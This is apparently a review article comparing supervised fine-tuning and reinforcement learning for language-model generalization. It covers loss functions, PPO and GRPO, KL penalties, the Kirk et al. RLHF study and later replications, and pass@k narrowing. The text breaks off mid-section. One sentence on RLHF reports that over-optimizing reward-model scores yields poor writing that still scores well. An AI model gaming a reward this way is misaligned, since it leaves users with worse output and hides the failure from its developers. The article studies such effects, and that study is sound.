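# Does reinforcement learning generalize beyond its training data better than supervised fine-tuning?

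## Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and what counts as generalization

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) are the two main ways of adapting a pretrained language model to a purpose. In SFT, the model learns to reproduce example answers token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). In RL, the model writes its own answers, and training raises the probability of those that receive a high reward. Researchers disagree about whether the choice between the two affects how well a model handles inputs unlike its training data. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) claims that RL generalizes better. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this view a prevailing narrative and argue that some of the reported failures of SFT come from short training, poor data or weak starting models.

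The question matters because a deployed model constantly receives inputs that were not in its training data. Users bring new topics and new languages, and their preferences drift, a standard example in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021). *Harnessing the Power of LLMs in Practice* (2023) listed the mismatch between users' data and training data among the common difficulties in deployment. It credited RL from human preferences with easing the problem and cited InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that sometimes followed instructions in languages that were scarce in its training data. Developers also use SFT and RL to teach conduct, such as refusing harmful requests, but they can check it only on inputs they thought to try.

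### The two objectives

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token across a very large body of text, most of it from the web. The resulting "base" model continues text but does not necessarily answer questions. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a base model that continues the prompt "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?". Post-training is everything done afterwards to turn such a model into an assistant, mainly with SFT and RL.

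Both tools act on the model's policy, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$: the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ produces the answer $y$ to the prompt $x$. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, set the two losses side by side in a form that makes them easy to compare:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\beta}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

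$$L_{\text{RL}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[A(x,y)\,\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, $D$ is the collection of training prompts, and $\pi_\beta$ is the source of the example answers, such as human writers, a stronger model or a filtered dataset. The advantage $A(x,y)$ is positive for answers better than the model's usual ones and negative for worse ones. Training lowers each loss by making small changes to $\theta$. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is a sum over tokens, and training on the SFT loss raises the probability of every token in the example answer given the tokens before it. As Lambert points out, this is the same loss used in pretraining, applied to different text and with the prompt masked so that the model does not learn to imitate users'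 questions.

RL tries to maximize the average reward, $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\, y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(x,y)]$, where $r(x,y)$ scores an answer. The reward itself is usually not differentiable, since it may come from a program that marks an answer right or wrong. But the identity $\nabla \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla \log \pi_\theta$ turns the gradient of the average reward into an average of $r(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which can be estimated by sampling answers from $\pi_\theta$. Subtracting a baseline that depends only on the prompt leaves the expected gradient unchanged and makes the estimate less noisy. The reward minus its baseline is the simplest form of the advantage.

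Two differences between the formulas recur throughout the research on this question. The first is where the training answers come from. In SFT they come from an outside source and stay fixed, while in RL the current version of the model produces them (they are "on-policy" data), so they change as the model changes. The second is whether training lowers the probability of bad answers. RL does this when a sampled answer has a negative advantage, and plain SFT has no equivalent. A method can have one of these features without the other, as two methods included by Shenfeld and colleagues show. 1–0 Reinforce sets $A=1$ for correct answers and $A=0$ for incorrect ones, which amounts to sampling from the model and running SFT on whatever it got right. The data are on-policy, but training doesn't push incorrect answers down. SimPO learns from a fixed set of good and bad answers, so it pushes bad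 answers down without using on-policy data.

The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the SFT gradient can be rewritten as an RL gradient in which the reward is $1/\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ if the sampled answer matches the example exactly, and zero otherwise. If the model gives the example answer a probability of 0.01, it would sample that answer once in a hundred tries on average and receive a reward of 100. At a probability of 0.0001, it would sample the answer once in ten thousand tries and receive 10,000. The two factors cancel, so SFT pushes up the log-probability of an example equally hard however unlikely the example is under the model. RL with an ordinary reward of 1 for a correct answer would seldom encounter the first answer and almost never the second, so it mostly reinforces things the model already does some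 of the time. This limits what RL can teach, but it is also a plausible reason why RL might disturb a model less than SFT does.

### Algorithms, penalties and sources of reward

Most of the RL experiments in this literature use one of two algorithms. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) takes several update steps on each batch of sampled answers, and stops pushing on a token once the ratio of its new probability to its old one has moved past a set limit in the intended direction. To estimate advantages it trains a second network that predicts, token by token, how much reward is still to come. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) keeps the limit and drops the second network. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and scores each against the rest:

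$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If two of eight answers are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight answers are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the prompt contributes nothing to the reward signal.

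Many RL set-ups add a penalty for straying from the starting model. The full objective becomes

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before RL and $\beta$ sets how much straying costs. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another: $\text{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$. It is zero when the two coincide, and it depends on their order. If $P$ splits its probability evenly between two answers while $Q$ puts 0.9 on one and 0.1 on the other, $\text{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$ is about 0.51 and $\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ about 0.37 (with natural logarithms). In the order used for the penalty, the cost is heaviest where the new policy favors answers that the old one hardly ever gave.

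The penalty is a possible confounder, since it would keep an RL-trained model close to its starting point whatever else RL does. But many RL set-ups for reasoning no longer use it, according to Lambert, and Shenfeld and colleagues trained their RL models without it.

RL also has two varieties, which differ in the source of the reward. In RL from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices. The usual version gives each answer a score and takes the probability that a person prefers the first answer to be $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two scores and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. An answer that scores two points higher therefore has about an 88 percent chance of being preferred. The policy then trains against those scores. Since they only approximate what people want, optimizing too strongly for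 them can produce bad writing that still scores well, which is a large part of why RLHF relies on the KL penalty. In RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check replaces the reward model. For example, a program compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs code against tests. Such a check is usually harder to exploit, but it exists only for tasks with checkable results, which excludes tone, tact and most of what people mean by good conduct. So a finding about RLVR on mathematics may not apply to RLHF on refusals.

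### What the comparisons actually compare

When SFT and RL are compared, the RL model has usually been through SFT as well. Lambert describes the recipe behind InstructGPT as SFT on roughly 10,000 examples, then a reward model, then RL. Tülu 3, an openly documented model from 2024, went through SFT on about a million examples and a round of preference training before a small RLVR stage on about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, alternated between the two methods, with SFT on more than 100,000 reasoning samples, large-scale RL, SFT again on about 800,000 samples, and a last round of RL. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* also begins RL from an SFT checkpoint, and it reports that SFT was still necessary to stabilize the format of the model's output so that RL could deliver its gains. Many of these experiments therefore compare SFT followed by RL with more SFT, and a better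 result for the former does not show that RL could have achieved it alone.

In one exception, *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied GRPO directly to Alibaba's pretrained Qwen models, without adding an SFT stage first. A second difficulty, also present in their set-up, is deciding when the two methods have had the same data. Matching the prompts does not settle this, because their RL runs sampled eight answers to every prompt, whereas the usual SFT dataset holds one correct answer to each. A summary of the experiment could describe any of three SFT sets as "the same training data": one with a single correct answer for each prompt solved during RL (about 10,000 examples), one that matches the number of correct answers sampled during RL (about 39,000), or one that matches all the answers, including wrong ones (about 138,000).

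### Three meanings of generalization

Test inputs are in-distribution (ID) when they come from the same source as the training inputs and out-of-distribution (OOD) when they come from a different one. An ID test normally uses fresh inputs too, so a good ID score already requires more than reciting the training set. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives the OOD case a formal definition. In simplified notation, the quantity of interest is

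$$R_Q(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big],$$

the average reward when prompts come from a new distribution $Q$ in place of the training distribution $P$. The definition assumes that someone can still score answers to the new prompts. That holds for unit tests on new programs or a mathematics checker on new problems. It is much less secure for honesty or harmlessness, where an unfamiliar situation may leave people unsure what the right answer was.

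OOD here means outside the fine-tuning data, not outside all the data the model was trained on. A model fine-tuned on mathematics and tested on programming was very likely pretrained on a lot of code, so an "OOD" success may owe more to pretraining than to fine-tuning.

Researchers use "generalization" for quite different shifts between training and test data. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) collects RL studies on transfer between languages, from geometry to algebra, and between whole domains, and adds its own test on new combinations of familiar parts. It helps to separate three things when comparing SFT with RL.

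One test of generalization gives the model the kind of problem it trained on, but with unfamiliar inputs, new combinations of known steps or a changed rule. Failure suggests that the model learned surface features of its examples instead of the procedure.

**Transfer to other domains** occurs when training on one subject improves performance on another, such as when mathematics practice helps with science questions. Ren and colleagues test for this by fine-tuning on 20,480 mathematics problems whose example answers include a long chain of thought (the reasoning written out before the final answer). They count mathematics benchmarks as in-domain, and programming, graduate-level science and broad knowledge as out-of-domain. They test instruction following, truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests separately, so that gains in reasoning don't obscure declines in these behaviors.

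**Retention of earlier abilities.** A model may lose some of its earlier abilities when it learns a new task, which researchers call forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues measure forgetting by training a model on one task and then testing it on unrelated benchmarks.

Ren and colleagues rightly complain that many comparisons of SFT and RL measure retention, but readers take them as evidence about new generalization. The two are easy to confuse because the same benchmark can measure both. Suppose a model solves 40 percent of a set of programming problems before any training on mathematics. If it solves 50 percent afterwards, some of what it learned transferred to programming, and if it solves 30 percent, it lost some of its programming ability. If it still solves 40 percent, nothing may have changed, or a gain and a loss may have cancelled out. Drawing any of these conclusions requires the score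 from before training.

### Absolute performance and the generalization gap

Even with the kind of shift settled, two measures of success can rank the same models in opposite orders. One is the OOD score itself. The other is the generalization gap, the ID score minus the OOD score, and *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* defines the ability to generalize by how small this gap is. Take two invented models:

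| | ID score | OOD score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Model B | 60 | 50 | 10 |

Model A is better on the unfamiliar inputs, so it is the better choice for use on them, but Model B's score drops less when the inputs change. Researchers could therefore truthfully report that either model "generalizes better". The gap between a model's two scores can also be small for bad reasons. A model that learned nothing from training and scores 40 on both tests has a gap of zero.

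The gap also doesn't show whether training improved or worsened a model's OOD performance. Suppose A and B were both trained from a base model that scored 55 on the OOD test. Then training raised A's OOD score by five points and lowered B's by five, even though B has the smaller gap. Gaps are easiest to interpret between models with equal ID scores, because any difference between the gaps must then come from the OOD scores. Shenfeld and colleagues apply the same idea to retention. They trained dozens of models with each method, varying the settings, and compared how much earlier ability the models kept at a given level of performance on the new task.

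## RLHF against supervised fine-tuning on summaries and instructions

Most early work on RLHF tested models on the same kind of input they had trained on. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023, presented at ICLR 2024), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues also tested them on unfamiliar inputs, comparing the model after SFT with the model after RL. Later authors cite the paper as evidence that RLHF generalizes better, but the results only partly support that claim.

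### The experiment

All the main experiments start from LLaMA 7B, a pretrained model from Meta with seven billion parameters. For the summarization task, Kirk and colleagues ran SFT on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries. They trained a reward model on roughly 64,000 comparisons in which paid annotators picked the better of two summaries, then used PPO to train the SFT model against it, with a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.05$. The ID test used other Reddit posts, and the OOD test used news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*.

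For instruction following, they took models that the developers of AlpacaFarm, a framework for research on learning from human feedback, had already trained from LLaMA 7B. The SFT model had learned to imitate answers from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, and the reward model had learned from human preferences between the SFT model's own answers. Here there were three test sets:

- a new batch of instructions, generated in the same way as the training set (ID)
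- AlpacaEval, a collection of instructions from several public datasets (OOD)
- Sequential Instructions, which Kirk and colleagues generated themselves (OOD). Each request contains several connected steps, such as sorting five emotions into two categories and then explaining the choice.

For each input, GPT-4 compared the model's answer with a reference answer and chose the better one. The win rate is the share of inputs on which it chose the model's answer. People wrote the reference summaries, and text-davinci-003 wrote the reference answers to instructions. The win rate is a slightly awkward measure for SFT on instructions because the SFT model was trained to imitate text-davinci-003, and a perfect imitator would win only about half the time. In a second measure, GPT-4 compared the answers of two trained models directly.

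The third method in the comparison was best-of-16 sampling. The SFT model generates 16 answers, the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring one becomes the output. Best-of-16 uses the same human preferences as RLHF but never changes the SFT model's parameters.

### Higher scores, mostly similar gaps

RLHF had a higher win rate than SFT on every test set, ID and OOD. The generalization gaps give a different picture:

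| Training and OOD test | Order of win rates | Generalization gap |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, tested on news | Best-of-16, RLHF, SFT | Similar for all three |
| AlpacaFarm instructions, tested on AlpacaEval | RLHF, best-of-16, SFT | Similar for all three |
| AlpacaFarm instructions, tested on Sequential Instructions | RLHF, best-of-16, SFT | Clearly smaller for RLHF than for SFT |

On two of the three shifts, RLHF started from a higher score and lost about as much as SFT did. It lost clearly less only on the multi-step instructions. Kirk and colleagues suggest that RLHF's advantage may grow with the size of the shift, which could explain why RLHF models do so well with real users, whose requests often differ a lot from the training data.

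The direct comparisons add a little support. RLHF's win rate over SFT was about 3.5 percentage points higher on AlpacaEval than on the ID test, and best-of-16's was higher by about the same amount. Kirk and colleagues take this as a sign that both methods generalize better than SFT even where the gaps look equal. But the ID set has only 1,033 instructions and AlpacaEval has 805. If GPT-4 judged each instruction once, the 95 percent margin of error on the difference between the two win rates would be about four to five points, so the increase could have been due to chance.

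In their discussion, Kirk and colleagues call the results "mixed" once they take ID performance into account. They write that RLHF generalized better than SFT on the hardest instruction-following shift, but similarly or slightly worse on the easier ones. They base the second claim partly on the direct comparisons, which is hard to reconcile with the 3.5-point rise on AlpacaEval. In the abstract, they don't mention that the results were mixed, and write that RLHF generalizes better than SFT to new inputs, particularly as the shift grows. In their conference slides, they also summarize the result as "RLHF is better than SFT", although they end by saying that the choice between the two depends on the use.

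Later citations tend to simplify the study's findings. For example, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) credits the study with showing that RLHF improves generalization and reduces diversity, and adds that SFT leads to overfitting. It doesn't mention that most of the gaps were similar.

### What best-of-16 shows about the reward model

Unlike SFT, RLHF uses extra information from human preferences and trains the model on it with RL. Best-of-16 helps separate the effects of these two differences because it uses the preference information without the RL.

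On summaries, best-of-16 beat RLHF on both Reddit posts and news articles. Selecting outputs with the reward model was therefore enough to produce all of RLHF's improvement over SFT and more, so the better news summaries should not be credited to RL itself.

The reward model also generalized well to news, matching human preferences on 71.6 percent of news comparisons, against 75.8 percent for Reddit. Human annotators agree with one another less often about news summaries (about 66 percent of the time, against about 70 percent for Reddit), so the reward model may not have become any worse at judging summaries. Kirk and colleagues use this to explain why best-of-16 and SFT had the same generalization gap. If the SFT model wrote worse summaries of news and the reward model also became worse at choosing among them, best-of-16 should have had a larger gap than SFT. It did not, so the loss probably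 came from the SFT model's writing.

RLHF beat best-of-16 on all three instruction sets, so RL may have added something beyond the reward model there. Kirk and colleagues did not investigate why the methods ranked differently on the two tasks, and they warn that the training procedures were not identical. One possibility is that the SFT model seldom produced a good answer for the reward model to choose, whereas RL can make good answers more frequent. If the SFT model succeeds on 5 percent of attempts, 16 independent attempts will include at least one success 56 percent of the time. If it succeeds on 0.1 percent, that falls to 1.6 percent.

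The control is imperfect, however, because best-of-16 uses the reward model on each new input at test time, while an RLHF model does not. This gives best-of-16 an advantage whenever the reward model generalizes well, but it also requires far more compute per answer.

### The cost in diversity

Kirk and colleagues also measured how varied the models' outputs were, using three metrics on 16 sampled summaries for each of 500 inputs. The first measures variety of wording by counting distinct sequences of one to five words, with a correction for length. The second measures variety of content by converting each summary into a vector with the Sentence-BERT model and calculating how far apart the vectors are. The third uses a model trained to recognize whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and rates a set of outputs as more diverse if it contains more contradictions and fewer implications.

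They applied each metric in two ways. Per-input diversity compares the 16 summaries of the same post. Across-input diversity compares one summary from each of the 500 posts, to test whether a model writes in much the same way regardless of the post.

RLHF had much lower per-input diversity than SFT in both wording and content. Its across-input diversity was also lower, but by a much smaller margin. Best-of-16 was about as diverse across inputs as SFT on these two metrics, or more so, so the reward model alone cannot explain RLHF's lower across-input diversity. The LLaMA models did not differ meaningfully on the logical metric.

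The effect was even starker in a second set of summarization experiments with OPT, an older family of Meta models, in five sizes from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. At the largest size, the average per-input scores were:

| Metric | SFT | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Content | 0.45 | 0.06 |

The RLHF model gave almost the same summary every time it was asked to summarize the same post. Across different inputs, though, the two models had identical scores on all three metrics at this size. Kirk and colleagues describe their across-input results as the first rigorous demonstration that RLHF can push a model toward one style regardless of the input. The OPT figures suggest that this tendency is weak or depends on the model, while the loss of diversity for a single input is large and consistent.

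For instruction following, diversity did not differ meaningfully in initial tests. Kirk and colleagues suspect that this result is due to the metrics, which suit outputs of about a sentence. Answers to instructions are much longer, and RLHF models also write longer answers than the other models, which distorts most diversity scores. The study therefore shows a large loss of diversity on short summaries but leaves open whether the same happens in ordinary chat.

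Kirk and colleagues tried several strengths of KL penalty and found that a larger penalty lowered both performance and per-input diversity, even though it pulls the RLHF model toward the more varied SFT model. They do not explain why RLHF narrows outputs. SFT may also affect diversity in its own way, since *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* reports that SFT and reward-based training change different kinds of diversity.

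### How far the evidence goes

The case for better generalization in the narrow sense rests mainly on Sequential Instructions, where the study compares only one SFT model with one RLHF model, both from AlpacaFarm. It is also unclear whether this test set represents a larger shift in the usual sense. Janiak and colleagues measured how similar each test set's prompts were to the SFT training prompts, using the cosine similarity of their average embeddings (vectors that represent meaning). The ID test scored 0.134, AlpacaEval 0.079 and Sequential Instructions 0.150, so by this measure the multi-step instructions were closer to the training data than the ID test was. Janiak and colleagues point out that these instructions were harder, but their subject matter and wording were not especially unfamiliar. The result may therefore show that RLHF copes better with demanding requests, not with unfamiliar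 ones.

Answer length is another possible explanation. Janiak and colleagues note that the AlpacaFarm PPO model strongly tends to write long answers. A three-step request needs a longer answer than a one-step request, so a model that learned to write long answers would be more likely to complete every step. If GPT-4 also favors answers just for being longer, the win rate would rise further. Kirk and colleagues did not control for length in their win rates.

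Kirk and colleagues did check the GPT-4 judge for summaries. On existing sets of human preferences, it chose the same summary as the annotators 71.7 percent of the time for Reddit and 65.5 percent for news, close to the rate at which people agree with one another. They also had people judge outputs from the SFT and RLHF models on 25 inputs from each summarization test set, with two raters for each output:

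| Win rate against the reference | Reddit, SFT | Reddit, RLHF | News, SFT | News, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 40% | 40% | 8% | 24% |
| Human raters | 40% | 48% | 30% | 30% |

Kirk and colleagues read this as good agreement. But on news, GPT-4 preferred the RLHF summaries to the references three times as often as it preferred the SFT summaries, while the human raters saw no difference. GPT-4 and the human raters also disagreed about which method lost more between Reddit and news. By GPT-4's judgments, SFT lost 32 points and RLHF lost 16, while by the human judgments, SFT lost 10 and RLHF lost 18. With 25 inputs, 8 percent is only two summaries, so the sample is too small to show whether GPT-4 was right, which matters most for the OOD comparison.

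The OPT experiments are some evidence that the results don't depend on one model. Kirk and colleagues split the Reddit data in three ways, by post length, sentiment and forum, and each time trained on one part and tested on the other. At the largest model size, best-of-N (with 64 samples this time) again did best, followed by RLHF and then SFT, and this order held on the OOD part of all three splits. The gap between in-distribution and OOD scores also shrank more clearly with model size for RLHF than for SFT. Here, another reward model, trained on the full set of preferences, scored the summaries. This probably favors RLHF and best-of-N, because both optimize for reward-model scores.

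### Replications with newer methods and models

Two studies from 2026 revisit the comparison and add methods that learn from preferences without RL. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO). It takes a fixed set of prompts, each with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, and minimizes

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

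The loss falls as the preferred answer's probability, measured relative to the starting model, increases compared with the rejected answer's. Training uses no separate reward model and samples no answers from the model. Both studies also include two related methods, KTO, which uses single answers labeled good or bad, and ORPO, which adds a preference term to the ordinary SFT loss. Comparing PPO with these methods tests whether RL matters once every method has preference data.

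Janiak and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the student workshop of the 2026 EACL conference on computational linguistics, stayed close to the original set-up. They used LLaMA 7B, the AlpacaFarm SFT model and the same three instruction tests, but trained their own PPO model and had a larger model, LLaMA-3.1-70B, judge separate qualities of each answer. On factuality, meaning how accurately and completely a model answers, these are the percentages of answers that the judge rated at least as good as the reference:

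| Method | ID | AlpacaEval | Sequential Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 76.1 | 62.0 | 75.8 |
| Best-of-16 | 78.7 | 64.0 | 79.5 |
| PPO | 76.2 | 58.9 | 74.5 |
| DPO | 77.9 | 63.4 | 82.7 |
| KTO | 78.3 | 65.8 | 83.9 |

By these figures, PPO has no advantage over SFT, and SFT loses almost nothing on the multi-step instructions. However, another table in the same paper implies PPO scores of 65.7 on AlpacaEval and 84.2 on Sequential Instructions, which would put it clearly ahead of SFT. Janiak and colleagues conclude that SFT was the weakest method on factuality, which fits only the second set of PPO figures. Their factuality results therefore can't settle whether PPO generalizes better than SFT. DPO and KTO, which don't use on-policy data, did better than SFT on both OOD tests.

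The differences were much larger on safety. At a sampling temperature of 1.0, the SFT model wrongly answered 91 percent of the harmful requests in one OOD set, against 2 percent for PPO. This is a poor comparison of the training methods because the SFT model saw no safety data and all the others did. PPO and DPO had the same safety data, and DPO also wrongly answered about 2 percent. On a second OOD set, the figures were 18 percent for PPO and 11 percent for DPO. The KTO and ORPO models wrongly answered harmful requests more often, so the training method still mattered, but RL was not the only method that did well.

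Best-of-16 chose among the SFT model's answers using PPO's reward model, which was trained on the safety data, yet it still wrongly answered 74 percent of the requests in the first set. Selection did little for a model that rarely refused, whereas training against the same reward model changed how often it refused. This is stronger evidence than the original study offers that RL can change behavior in a way that selection cannot, although DPO did so too.

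Janiak and colleagues also found that their own PPO model, unlike the AlpacaFarm model, did not tend to write long answers. They attribute the difference to the safety examples in the training data. RLHF therefore does not always lead to long answers. The methods differed little in diversity, as in the original tests on instructions.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, repeated the shift from Reddit to news with two newer base models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. They ran SFT on Reddit summaries, followed by PPO, GRPO or one of the methods without RL on Reddit preferences, and used GPT-5-nano as the judge. The gaps, in percentage points, depended heavily on the base model:

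| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 23.5 | 4.1 |
| SFT, then PPO | −15.4 | 6.5 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 3.8 | 8.3 |

With Llama, GRPO raised the win rate on news from 36.1 to 58.8 percent and removed most of the gap between Reddit and news, and PPO did better on news than on Reddit. KTO, which used the same Reddit preferences without RL, left a gap of 30 points. With OLMo, both RL methods had larger gaps than SFT, even though they scored slightly higher on news (41.7 percent for PPO and 42.8 for GRPO, against 39.0). The OLMo results repeat the original pattern of higher scores without smaller gaps, while the Llama results match the stronger claim usually made for RL, that it also shrinks the gap.

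RL does not always produce a higher OOD score than SFT. Karouzos and colleagues also trained models on questions from a Reddit forum about engineering and tested them on questions about cooking. On the cooking questions, OLMo had a win rate of 57.3 percent before any training and 64.4 percent after SFT. Adding RL (PPO or GRPO) on the engineering preferences lowered it to about 58 percent.

The choice of SFT data often made as much difference as the choice of method. When Karouzos and colleagues trained Llama on both Reddit and news summaries during SFT, with no preference training, its win rate on news rose from 36.1 to 57.3 percent, close to the 58.8 percent that GRPO reached with Reddit data alone. News was no longer OOD for this SFT model, but a developer who can collect even unranked examples from the new setting may get most of the benefit of RL without using RL.

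## Whether reinforcement learning narrows a model's outputs

Kirk and colleagues got near-identical summaries from an RLHF model, which matters little when a user wants one good summary. But a model that tries the same approach to a mathematics problem every time will keep failing if the approach is wrong. Researchers who study reasoning models therefore count how many problems a model can solve given many attempts at each.

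### Repeated attempts at the same problem

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its expected pass@k on that problem is $1-(1-p)^k$. Researchers usually sample more than $k$ answers to reduce noise. With $n$ answers, of which $c$ are correct, the estimate is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

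the chance that a random choice of $k$ of them includes a correct one.

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and it can rise while pass@k falls. Suppose training raises a model's success rate on one problem from 5 to 90 percent and lowers it on another from 2 to 0.05 percent. Average pass@1 rises from 3.5 to 45 percent. Average pass@256 falls from nearly 100 to 56 percent, because the model now has a 12 percent chance of solving the second problem in 256 attempts.

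Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that other developers had trained with RLVR, without an SFT stage first. The RL models were ahead at $k=1$, but the base models caught up when $k$ reached the tens or hundreds, then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science and mathematics problems, the 32B base model led by about 9 points at $k=128$. On the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 competition, the 7B base model solved 23 at least once. Its RL version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

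A model can reach the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the chains of thought behind correct answers to the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Each model had 25 problems that it solved at least once but in less than 5 percent of attempts. The base model had at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of its 25, and the RL model for 23. Programming benchmarks, where a lucky guess would almost never pass the tests, showed the same trend.

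Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions that the base model could already produce, but doesn't teach it fundamentally new reasoning. Part of their evidence is that the base model assigns high probability to the RL model's answers, but they checked this on only two AIME problems.

Their most informative experiment for generalization followed a single GRPO run on 2,000 competition problems. The ID test used other problems from the same collection, and the OOD test was MATH500, a separate and easier benchmark:

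| Qwen2.5-7B | ID pass@1 | ID pass@256 | OOD pass@1 | OOD pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Most of the improvement in accuracy came in the first 150 steps, with almost no loss in pass@256. The next 300 steps raised ID accuracy by about three points and lowered pass@256 by more than four. On the OOD test, the final model was only 0.8 points below the base model at $k=256$, or four problems out of 500, though scores this close to 100 leave little room for a difference. Yue and colleagues also compared six RL algorithms. All six scored slightly higher than the base model on MATH500 at $k=256$, and three did so on the ID test, so even in their data the base model does not always score higher at large $k$.

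Three experiments tested possible explanations for the narrowing. Raising the RL model's sampling temperature to match the base model's randomness recovered only a little of what was lost. Adding a small KL penalty ($\beta=0.001$) left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse, which is surprising because the penalty is meant to keep the model close to its starting point. Sampling 32 answers per prompt during training instead of 8 helped slightly.

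By contrast, a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning trained with SFT on that model's long chains of thought, had a higher pass@k than its base model at every $k$ tested. SFT can therefore add solutions that RL did not find, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method, because the example answers also contained information from a much stronger model.

### Training for too long

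In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) accept that pass@k falls but dispute what Yue and colleagues infer from it. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs (passes through the training problems). Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent. Over the full run, the share of training devoted to problems on which the model already got at least seven of eight sampled answers right grew from 16 to 64 percent. Most of the later updates therefore went to problems it could already solve reliably.

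Chen and colleagues base their argument on the slope of pass@k, which is $1-(1-p)^k$ when each sampled answer has probability $p$ of being correct. The slope with respect to $p$ is $k(1-p)^{k-1}$. For $k=256$, it is 256 when $p$ is near zero and less than a trillionth when $p=1/8$. By this measure, a problem is already solved once the model gets one of eight sampled answers right, and further training on it can only shift probability among the answers. They somewhat overstate the point, because one success in eight may be luck. A problem with $p=0.005$ has a 4 percent chance of producing at least one success in eight samples, and its pass@256 is only 72 percent.

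They also ran an experiment that supports the argument more directly. When they trained only on problems with no correct answer among the eight samples, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Training on problems with higher success rates lowered pass@256, and the decline grew with the success rate. Eight wrong answers would give GRPO no training signal, but this set-up gives each wrong answer a reward of −1, so training can make it less likely. The improvement therefore seems to come from lowering the probability of wrong answers, which plain SFT cannot do.

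Chen and colleagues also report that early in standard RLVR training, the model began solving some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but stopped solving a larger number of others. This is weaker evidence of new ability, because a model with a 0.002 probability of solving a problem on each attempt has a 60 percent chance of failing all 256. A second batch of attempts from the unchanged base model would therefore solve some of these problems too. Still, the experiment on unsolved problems shows that a fall in total pass@k under ordinary training doesn't establish a limit on what RL can teach.

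### Why the objective favors a few answers

The KL-regularized objective has an exact solution, which helps explain the narrowing. For a single prompt, define

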